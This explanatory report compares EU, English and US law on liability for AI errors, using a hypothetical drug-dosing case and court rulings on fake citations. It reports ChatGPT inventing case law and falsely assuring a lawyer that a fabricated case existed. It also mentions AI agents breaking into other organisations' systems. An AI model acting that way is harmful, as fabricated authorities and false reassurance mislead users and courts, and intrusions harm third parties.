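Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

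These duties go further than the control Huang and colleagues called for, which an off switch could provide. A hospital that allowed a competent doctor 24 seconds for each note would struggle to argue that she had the necessary support. But the Act does not set a minimum time or a rate of errors that the overseer must catch, so much will depend on standards and on what regulators accept.

The list of high-risk systems includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that assists judges, but not ordinary research tools for lawyers. A drafting assistant that recommends doses may be high-risk because it is a medical device, though one that only formats orders may not be.

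The duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council approved a package in June that postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective, and the recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. Until the AI Act's logging duty applies, the patient would need to show a breach of some other safety rule for the presumption to apply, perhaps one in medical device law.

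Separate duties already apply to developers of general-purpose models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The office can demand information about a company's safety practices and impose fines.

### What the EU lost with the AI Liability Directive

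The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over AI under national fault rules. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes the directive's main tool, a presumption of causality. The claimant would have to prove that the defendant had broken a relevant legal duty and that the AI's output, or its failure to produce an output, had caused the damage. If it was also reasonably likely that the defendant's fault had influenced the output or the failure to produce it, the court would presume this influence.

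A person harmed by an AI system often knows that a company was careless but cannot show how this affected a particular output. The presumption would have filled that gap, including in claims against deployers, which the Product Liability Directive mostly does not cover. The proposal also covered losses that national fault law compensates but that directive does not, such as financial loss and discrimination. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's system might have benefited.

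The Commission's withdrawn proposal probably would not have helped the patient in the cefepime case. The doctor's failure to check came after the assistant's output, so it had no influence on that output. The Commission had also explained in a recital that the proposal need not cover cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it. The withdrawal therefore matters most for systems that act without a professional in between, which are becoming more common as companies deploy AI agents.

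According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it had concluded that Parliament and the member states would not agree. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

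The Product Liability Directive already covers AI much as it covers a phone charger, at least when it injures someone. The AI Act does not compensate victims, so it cannot replace liability rules. The more serious gap is harm that a product claim does not cover, along with harm during testing, before a product reaches the market. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability law to cover testing, after incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that the Commission defended its decision to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and no new proposal has appeared.

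### England's reliance on negligence

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said in its statement of 7 July 2026 that existing English law can deal with most harm from AI. The statement is not law, but it may influence courts. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, so the hospital's non-delegable duty to its patients matters a good deal in the cefepime case, but its extent is uncertain. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court treated such a duty as a duty to ensure that others take care, which is less than a guarantee that nothing goes wrong. If the doctor, the hospital and the builder had all been careful and the assistant had still failed, the hospital might have a defence, although on Mishcon de Reya's reading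 it would probably still be liable.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which applies the taskforce's statement to clinical negligence, describes a harder case in which a clinician reasonably relies on an AI system that is wrong, and the patient is harmed. Because the clinician was not negligent, the claim against her fails, and the patient has to consider suing the tool's developer or supplier. This situation should become more common as these tools improve and relying on them becomes more reasonable.

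The patient would then want to claim under strict product liability, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover software on its own. According to Clyde & Co, a chatbot may fall outside the Act while a radiology machine with AI inside it may be covered. This distinction is hard to justify, since the same error could injure the same patient whether it came from the chatbot or the machine. The Law Commission intends to review the definition of a product, but Clyde & Co warned in July that any change might take some time.

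She would otherwise have to prove that the builder was negligent. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable for harm that a system causes while working autonomously. An assistant that submitted the cefepime order without asking a doctor would therefore expose its builder to a stronger claim, because nobody else would have had a chance to stop the error.

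Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI, so the same doctor could in theory face a claim for relying on it too much in one case and too little in another. The statement's example is a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did, and whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. At first, a radiologist who read scans unaided could easily find colleagues who did the same. If the evidence for the system became overwhelming, their support might no longer protect her. The same would apply to a doctor who refused to use an assistant that reliably catches dosing errors.

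The law firm Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. These notes would help everyone find out what happened, but writing them would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and a doctor with 300 notes to sign is unlikely to do it.

Besides the rule on material contribution, Whittaker mentions an exception to the usual rules on causation that lets some claimants succeed by proving that the defendant materially increased the risk of harm. The House of Lords created it in *Fairchild* (2002) for workers who had breathed asbestos at several employers and could not show which employer's asbestos had made them ill. Courts have kept the exception narrow, so it is unlikely to help a claimant harmed by an ordinary dosing error.

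Contributory negligence lets a court reduce damages when the victim was partly at fault. The taskforce gives the example of someone who asks an AI system for a driving route, knows that the route is dangerous, follows it anyway and gets hurt. The rule would not reduce damages for a hospital patient who never saw the order, but it could for a customer who acts on a bank chatbot's advice despite having good reason to doubt it. Such a customer at least has a clear defendant in the bank. Whittaker explains that a company will generally be liable for a chatbot's negligent misstatements if it presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf.

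### Chatbots as products in American courts

American product liability law varies by state, but most states recognise the three kinds of defect set out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). In a manufacturing defect, one item departs from its intended design. A design defect is a feature whose risks outweigh its benefits. A warning defect is a failure to warn users adequately of a hidden risk. A wrong answer from a language model does not fit the first category well, because the model that produced it is identical to the one that gave other users good answers. Most claims will therefore be about design or warnings.

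A product liability claim over software can succeed only if the court accepts that the software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia. It held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different.

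*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested that suggestion on a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with invented characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its two founders and Google. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than ideas or expressions within it.

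The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole lawsuit. Courthouse News reported that its lawyers cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Conway let the defendants invoke their users' right to receive speech, but she said she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the model's output was speech. Futurism quotes her as saying that the defendants had failed to explain why it would be.

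*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, since people use chatbots to get ideas, and a government that could freely censor the answers would be restricting what citizens may read. But a ruling that output is speech would not end every injury claim, because courts hold lawyers and doctors liable for bad advice even though they also work mainly by speaking and writing.

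The order against Google is relevant to model developers. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's finding that the allegations supported a theory that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app. A developer that helped a builder connect its model to hospital records would be in a position similar to the one Garcia alleged Google was in, while a developer that only sold access would be in a stronger position.

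The ruling has limited authority. It came before trial, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and it does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Character Technologies did not ask for dismissal under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of somebody else's content. The law does not protect a service from liability for content that it helped to create or develop. A company whose model composes an answer seems to have done that, though it might argue that the model was repeating a user's prompt or a web page. Courts have also allowed some claims about product design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a car crash sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed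 users' speed, because the claim concerned the company's own product. The cefepime patient's claim would be about a dose that the assistant composed, so Section 230 looks like a poor defence.

Warnings have helped a developer at least once. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, relying partly on the company's warnings that ChatGPT's answers could be false. The ruling is a weak guide to cases in which a busy doctor is misled, because it concerned defamation and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. Still, a developer has more to gain from a prominent warning in the United States than in the EU.

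### California's rule and the proposals in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company that argued this would be trying to avoid blame through a legal form of the agency laundering that Tsamados and colleagues described.

The law does not itself make anyone liable, and a claimant still has to prove her whole case. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. In the cefepime case, the builder could not defend itself by saying that the model did it, but it could argue that the doctor should have checked the dose.

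The RISE Act would protect developers much more. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced it in June 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of the current session in early January 2027. It would give developers immunity from civil claims over errors that occur when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their tools to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model and its design, and give professionals documentation of its known limits and failures. They would lose the immunity if they engaged in reckless or deliberate misconduct.

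The argument for the bill is that a licensed professional is best placed to judge whether to rely on a tool, provided the developer has been honest about it. The economic models partly support this, because professional liability works well when buyers can see how accurate the system is. But general documentation might not reveal how often an assistant gets doses wrong for people with kidney disease. If it did not, the doctor would be liable for a risk she could not measure, the cefepime patient would lose her claim against the developer, and the developer would have little financial reason to fix the fault.

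By contrast, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This fits the case of an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer. When a model drafts an order that a doctor must sign, it is less clear that the draft counts as an action by the model against the patient. The Act's wording could easily change, since a discussion draft comes before a formal bill.

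### The overdose in three legal systems

Suppose that the builder first sold the assistant in 2027 and that the EU country involved has carried out the directive.

| Defendant | EU | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | National law, usually on proof of fault | Negligence | Malpractice, on similar elements |
| Hospital | National law | Its own duty to patients, its own negligence, or the doctor's | Its own negligence, or the doctor's if it employs her |
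| Product builder | Defect, damage and causal link, with no proof of fault | Negligence, since software alone is probably not a product | Negligence, or a design or warning defect if the court accepts the assistant as a product |
| Model developer | The same as the builder, if its model was a defective component | Negligence, with poor prospects | Negligence, or a defect claim if its model was defective or it took a substantial part in the integration |

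On the original facts, the country matters less than it appears to from the table. The doctor signed an order without making an obvious check, so in all three systems the patient's simplest claim is against her or her hospital. Most lawyers would start with that claim because the hospital or the doctor's insurer can usually pay. Shoosmiths explains that a hospital in England can then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act, even if their contract gives the hospital no right to one.

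The legal systems differ when the doctor did nothing wrong. Suppose the screen wrongly displayed "adjusted for kidney function", the hospital had tested the assistant properly, and a competent colleague would also have signed. In the EU, the patient can still recover damages from the builder by proving a defect, and the false label would be strong evidence of one. In England, her claim would depend on the hospital's non-delegable duty or on proof that the builder was careless.

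An American patient would probably argue that the design was defective because a safer one was available, such as one linked to a dosing table. The builder would reply that it had warned the doctor. In many states, a maker of prescription drugs or medical devices can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, and builders will want the same rule for software. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* observes that there is little case law on duty, causation or the division of liability for such tools. But the patient's lawyers could draw on the lawsuits described in Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), in which patients sued developers and hospitals over older, defective software for managing care.

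If the harm were a lost lawsuit or a lost pension instead of seizures, the EU's advantage would disappear.

### Whether existing law is enough

The taskforce's lawyers accept that opaque AI makes causation hard to prove, but consider such problems "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. Courts found ways to compensate people for asbestos disease without waiting for a statute on asbestos. Relying on general principles also means that legislators don't have to define AI or write rules for today's products that may suit later ones badly. The cefepime case supports this view because the patient has a good claim in ordinary negligence.

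It gives her that claim largely because a doctor was careless. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more critical of negligence as a general solution, because negligence can produce harsh results where the defendant probably made some mistake but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. American courts faced the same difficulty with manufactured goods in the mid-twentieth century and responded by creating strict product liability.

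Strict liability for defects might not be enough either. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to identify a design defect in an AI system. This is probably too pessimistic for the drafting assistant, where a missing link to the kidney results would be easy to recognise. The warning is more persuasive for a model that gives one bad answer in ten thousand for no reason anyone can find. The EU's presumptions are meant to deal with such cases, but a court would still have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect that a tool will never fail or only that it will rarely fail.

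One alternative is to stop asking which party was at fault. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) would treat those behind a clinical AI system as a joint enterprise, so the patient would not have to separate their contributions. *Law Proofing the Future* considers liability without proof of fault workable, but prefers private insurance for unexpected losses, as with car accidents and medical bills. Insurance would pay the patient sooner than a lawsuit. But unless the insurer could recover its money from the builder, the builder would have less reason to prevent another overdose.

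The case for existing law also depends on enough disputes reaching a judgment to show how the old principles apply. *Garcia* could have produced an appeal ruling on whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech, but the parties settled. Companies with the most to lose from a clear precedent have good reason to settle the strongest claims, so courts may take many years to provide the certainty that a statute could provide at once.

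## Court records on AI errors in legal work

Courts have ruled many times on one kind of AI error, false citations in court filings, because these are easy to check and a judge can punish the lawyer who filed them even if nobody sues.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because he had missed a two-year time limit. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. Judge Castel found in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that ChatGPT invented cases when Schwartz asked it to "provide case law" and then to "show me more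 cases".

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague of more than 25 years, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. The court could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed excerpts that Schwartz had got from ChatGPT. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over one man's death and changed without explanation into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Its docket number belonged to an unrelated case. Schwartz had at some point asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that he could find the case in the main legal databases.

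Castel applied Rule 11 of the federal court rules. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal points rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A fake opinion does not count as existing law. Because Castel had raised the matter himself rather than at Avianca's request, he also had to find bad faith, which is harder to prove than carelessness. He found it partly in LoDuca's signing without any inquiry, and partly in what both men did after Avianca's warning. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. To get more time, LoDuca had falsely told the court that he was on vacation.

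The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March. The ruling, though famous, is therefore a limited guide to how courts treat honest mistakes.

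### Ayinde and the duty to check

Two years later, the High Court in England set out the duty more broadly in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister asked the court to order a London council to house a homeless man while the council reviewed his case. She cited five cases that do not exist, and wrote that a statute required the council to house him when the statute only allowed it to. When the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases, she drafted a reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors", and the man's law centre sent it. A judge ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

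She denied using AI for her research, and nobody proved that she had. In the High Court's view, she had either put in fake citations deliberately or used AI and then lied about it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because questions remained about the people who had trained and supervised her. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

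The second case was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The client had done the legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One fake decision carried the name of the judge who was reading the papers. This helped the solicitor, because nobody trying to deceive her would have cited it. Carelessness is not enough for contempt, so he too faced only a referral to his regulator.

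The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask at future hearings whether they had. The trainee said that nobody had checked her written work, but her chambers disputed this. If she was right, her position partly resembles that of the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, though a search of a free government website would have shown that all five cases were fake.

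### Sanctions in 2026

American courts have since imposed some penalties similar to Castel's and others much larger. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, has summarised several of the orders, and Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska ruling from early December.

| Case | Court | Sanction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Federal court in Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 | Fake cases, followed by a "correction" that deleted them but kept the statements of law they had supported |
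| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | Hallucinated material, and a lawyer who was not forthcoming about it |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before the court | The lawyers asked to correct the errors without disclosing that AI had caused them |
| *State v. Smith* | Nebraska Supreme Court, December 2026 | Referral to the court's disciplinary counsel | Two fictitious cases that the lawyer had not checked properly |

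The Oregon figure was the largest Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer. The judge there called the lawyer's partial correction a coverup. Two federal appeals courts, the Fifth and Ninth Circuits, wrote that more candour might have led to a lighter sanction. This gives lawyers a reason to admit errors, but it also makes the size of a sanction a poor measure of harm, since identical fake citations can lead to very different penalties depending on what the lawyer did next.

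Courts have treated law firms less consistently. The firm in *Mata* shared the penalty. In *Lnu*, the firm must file certifications for two years. But Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed made-up quotations attributed to real cases. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. His firm already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 people. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm. This outcome rewards firms for training people, which is sensible, but a firm's policy could end up protecting the firm better than its clients.

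### Why the signing lawyer answers

A lawyer who signs a filing makes a promise to the court about its contents. In addition to Rule 11, lawyers in New York must follow professional rules that forbid them to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or to leave one uncorrected. In England, solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, law firm managers must set clear policies on its use. The opinion sets no fixed amount of verification, which depends on the tool and the task. It is advisory because state courts make the binding rules, and some are adding to them. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.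 The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a special certification for AI but decided against it. Since Rule 11 already covers fake cases from any source, a separate certification might add little except a reminder.

Using a specialist product does not change a lawyer's duty. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher that owns Westlaw, and the Sixth Circuit said that even tools from trusted providers still carry a risk of error.

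The lawyer in *State v. Smith* said that she had not used generative AI to write the passage and could not explain where the two cases came from. The Nebraska court did not determine their source, but it still referred her, repeating that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. A court can therefore hold a lawyer accountable without knowing the model, the version or the prompt. To hold the product builder accountable, however, the patient in the cefepime case would need to show what its assistant did.

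Placing this duty on lawyers seems fair when the cases are invented. Schwartz and LoDuca controlled the filing and could have checked it for free, so they meet the traditional conditions for blame. The economists' test leads to the same conclusion, since looking up a citation takes less effort than most precautions. The duty is less obviously fair when an error takes hours of reading to find.

These rulings are also weak evidence about whether developers share the fault, because Rule 11 allows a judge to sanction only lawyers, law firms and parties to the case. Even if Castel had thought OpenAI mainly responsible for the fake opinions, he could not have fined it under that rule.

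### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has collected court decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2025. He had 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

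Vaquill published a more exact breakdown for the United States, based on a copy of the database it downloaded on 12 October. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers, with one entry in both groups and about 20 in neither. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, only 116 recorded a professional sanction. A sum of money appeared in 158, with a median of $3,000.

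Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction from court documents. He includes a decision in *AI Hallucination Cases* if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, which he calls a judgment call. An entry may record a warning rather than a punishment.

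The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate. It includes a bad filing only if somebody notices the error, a judge writes about it and connects it to AI, and Charlotin finds the decision. Nobody knows how many bad filings it misses, or how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so there is no total to divide the 2,334 by. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) mentions two studies that found writing flagged as AI-like in over 18% of filings by self-represented people. That gives a rough idea of how common AI use is in one group, but the flag does not show that the person also used AI to find cases.

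Comparisons between countries are just as risky. Charlotin's coverage is best in the United States because American court records are easier to get, so the country's large share of cases does not mean that its lawyers are more careless. British counts vary with what they include. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. The 25 include a case unrelated to legal research, in which a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could.

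The entries do not show which products fail most often. The AI tool is recorded as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and as "Unidentified" in 145. Courts named ChatGPT more often than any other tool, but it may simply have the most users. Between 30 and 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. An analysis on Social Science Space also found the writing assistant Grammarly among the tools, so some of the errors may have arisen during proofreading.

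The quarterly totals have been falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 by late November in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may well be right about the models, but the recent totals may be incomplete because decisions can take a while to reach him. Three years of alarming headlines may also have prompted more lawyers to check AI output.

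### Tests of legal research tools

To measure an error rate, researchers have to give a tool questions with known answers and check its responses. In the best-known test of this kind, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research products from 2024. The UNC library quotes their finding of hallucination rates between 17% and 33%. These products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of real documents and gives the model the relevant passages to write from. The Stanford team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it, so the figures do not show how often the tools invented cases. The results are now mainly of historical interest because both the models and the products built on them have changed a great deal since.

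Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, used public court records to build a newer test that evaluates whole briefs. In part of the test, the models could search a database of real cases. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. This isn't independent evidence, because Harvey has a commercial interest in how people see these models. Hicks's employer, the non-profit Free Law Project, supplied the records and offers free tools for checking citations. Still, better access to real cases would not remove these kinds of errors.

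Different errors also need different checks. Hicks notes that a free lookup tool catches a nonexistent case, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the argument. A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, catches cases that are no longer good law. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice a bad concession.

Courts are more likely to learn about fake cases than weak arguments, because opposing lawyers benefit from exposing a fake case but not from mentioning that the other side has given up a good argument. If invented cases keep declining while weak arguments remain, courts will sanction fewer lawyers, but clients may not be much better off.

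### Malpractice claims and the client's loss

Sanctions protect the court and sometimes reimburse the opposing party, but they do not compensate the lawyer's own client. Castel wrote that a Rule 11 fine is meant to deter, not compensate, and the $5,000 went into the court's registry. Avianca's lawyers had not asked for their costs. In *Ayinde*, the £4,000 went to the council, which had spent money searching for cases that did not exist. Some of the larger American sums also include the other side's legal fees.

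A client who wants compensation normally has to bring a malpractice claim, which in England means professional negligence or breach of contract. The Bar Council, which represents English barristers, warned them in 2024 that careless use of AI could lead to negligence claims, and the High Court quoted the warning in *Ayinde*. Malpractice claims are harder to count than sanctions because they are separate lawsuits, clients may bring them years later, and insurers can settle them without a published decision. Charlotin's database covers material that parties put before courts, so it would not normally record these claims.

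A client who sues a lawyer for citing imaginary cases would usually find breach of duty easy to prove if a court has already criticised the lawyer for it. Causation is harder to prove, because the client must show that proper work would have left him better off. In most American states, that means proving that he would probably have won the original case. English courts can compensate a client for losing a real chance of success, so a claim worth £100,000 with a 40% chance of winning might bring him £40,000.

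Mata would have struggled to recover damages over the fake cases. Judge Castel dismissed his lawsuit as out of time on the day he imposed the sanctions, so Mata would have had to show that a genuine argument could have saved the claim. Ayinde lost little or nothing, because the council had housed him before the judge dealt with costs.

The defendant in *State v. Smith* appears to have a stronger complaint, because the Nebraska court struck the fictitious citations from his appeal brief along with the arguments attached to them. But to win a malpractice claim, he would have to show that those arguments could have succeeded with real authority, and many American states also require a convicted client to prove that he was innocent. Professional discipline may therefore be the only consequence for his lawyer, even if the error hurt the defendant.

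A lawyer who has paid a client could try to recover the money from the company that sold the AI tool, though the lawyer's contract with that company may well prevent it.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

A few claimants have brought claims against the developer instead. In the clearest example in legal work, the claimant was the opponent of someone who had used ChatGPT. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that the release prevented it. According to the complaint against OpenAI, as quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she then filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, and later a new lawsuit.

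The insurer, Nippon Life (2026), sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists claims of interference with the settlement contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law. The insurer is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

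OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) summarises its argument as "ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot practise law". Not being a lawyer is a weak defence, since laws on unlicensed practice exist to stop non-lawyers from doing legal work. The claim that ChatGPT cannot practise law is stronger, because OpenAI can say that it supplies software which produces text on request, and that Dela Torre decided what to file. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT went beyond general information and drafted a motion for her particular dispute after she had told it about the settlement, which is what clients pay lawyers to do.

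The contract interference claim looks harder to win. Nippon Life would normally have to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intended to cause a breach. Nippon Life alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT "was aware of" the agreement, but text in one user's chat does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about it. On all three claims, OpenAI can also argue that Dela Torre's own choices caused the insurer's costs.

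The software's output reached the court without going through a licensed professional, so OpenAI has no such professional to blame. The RISE Act's proposed immunity for developers would not apply either, because it covers tools that a learned professional uses for a client. New York legislators responded to similar concerns with a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

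Kalish points out that Illinois has two statutes on the unlicensed practice of law. The 1917 statute bars corporations from providing legal services and looks like the obvious fit, but Nippon Life based its case against OpenAI on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the judge does not appear to have ruled by early December. If OpenAI wins because Nippon Life chose the wrong statute, another claimant could try the 1917 one.

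## Lawsuits and regulatory decisions on AI in medicine

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published judgment or announced settlement in a malpractice claim against a clinician for relying on generative AI. Patients have instead sued hospitals, insurers and OpenAI. A judge reads a lawyer's filing and can punish the lawyer for citing an invented case, but few outsiders read a doctor's orders, so a medical error usually becomes public only if a patient is hurt and somebody sues.

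| Who used the AI | Who has been sued | Main legal theory | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician | Nobody, as far as public records show | Malpractice | None |
| A hospital | Sharp HealthCare, over a generative note-taker | Recording patients without consent | No known ruling on the merits |
| An insurer or state agency | UnitedHealth, Humana, Cigna and several states, over systems that are not generative | Broken contracts, or violated rights | Some claims against insurers survived early challenges; judges stopped some state systems |
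| The patient | OpenAI and its chief executive | Defective product, negligence, unlicensed practice of medicine | No known ruling on liability |

### Clinicians who follow or reject AI advice

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that clinicians are safe from such claims. Insurers can settle these claims privately, as they can claims against lawyers, and a patient who never learned that software drafted an order may not mention AI in a complaint about a wrong dose.

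An American court would probably hold a doctor who used AI to the same standard as in any other malpractice case. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a new restatement of malpractice law. Under it, a doctor owes the care, skill and knowledge that similar doctors would regard as competent in the same circumstances.

A doctor is generally liable only if she departs from accepted practice and this injures the patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this rule to AI in a 2019 article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose an AI system recommends a cancer drug at several times the usual dose. If the doctor follows the advice and it is wrong, she could be liable. If she gives the usual dose and the patient does worse than he might have, she is probably not liable, even if the AI was right. Doctors therefore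 have a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the benefit of a system that is better than they are. This would change if accepted practice came to include following such systems, as the English taskforce's example of the radiologist suggests.

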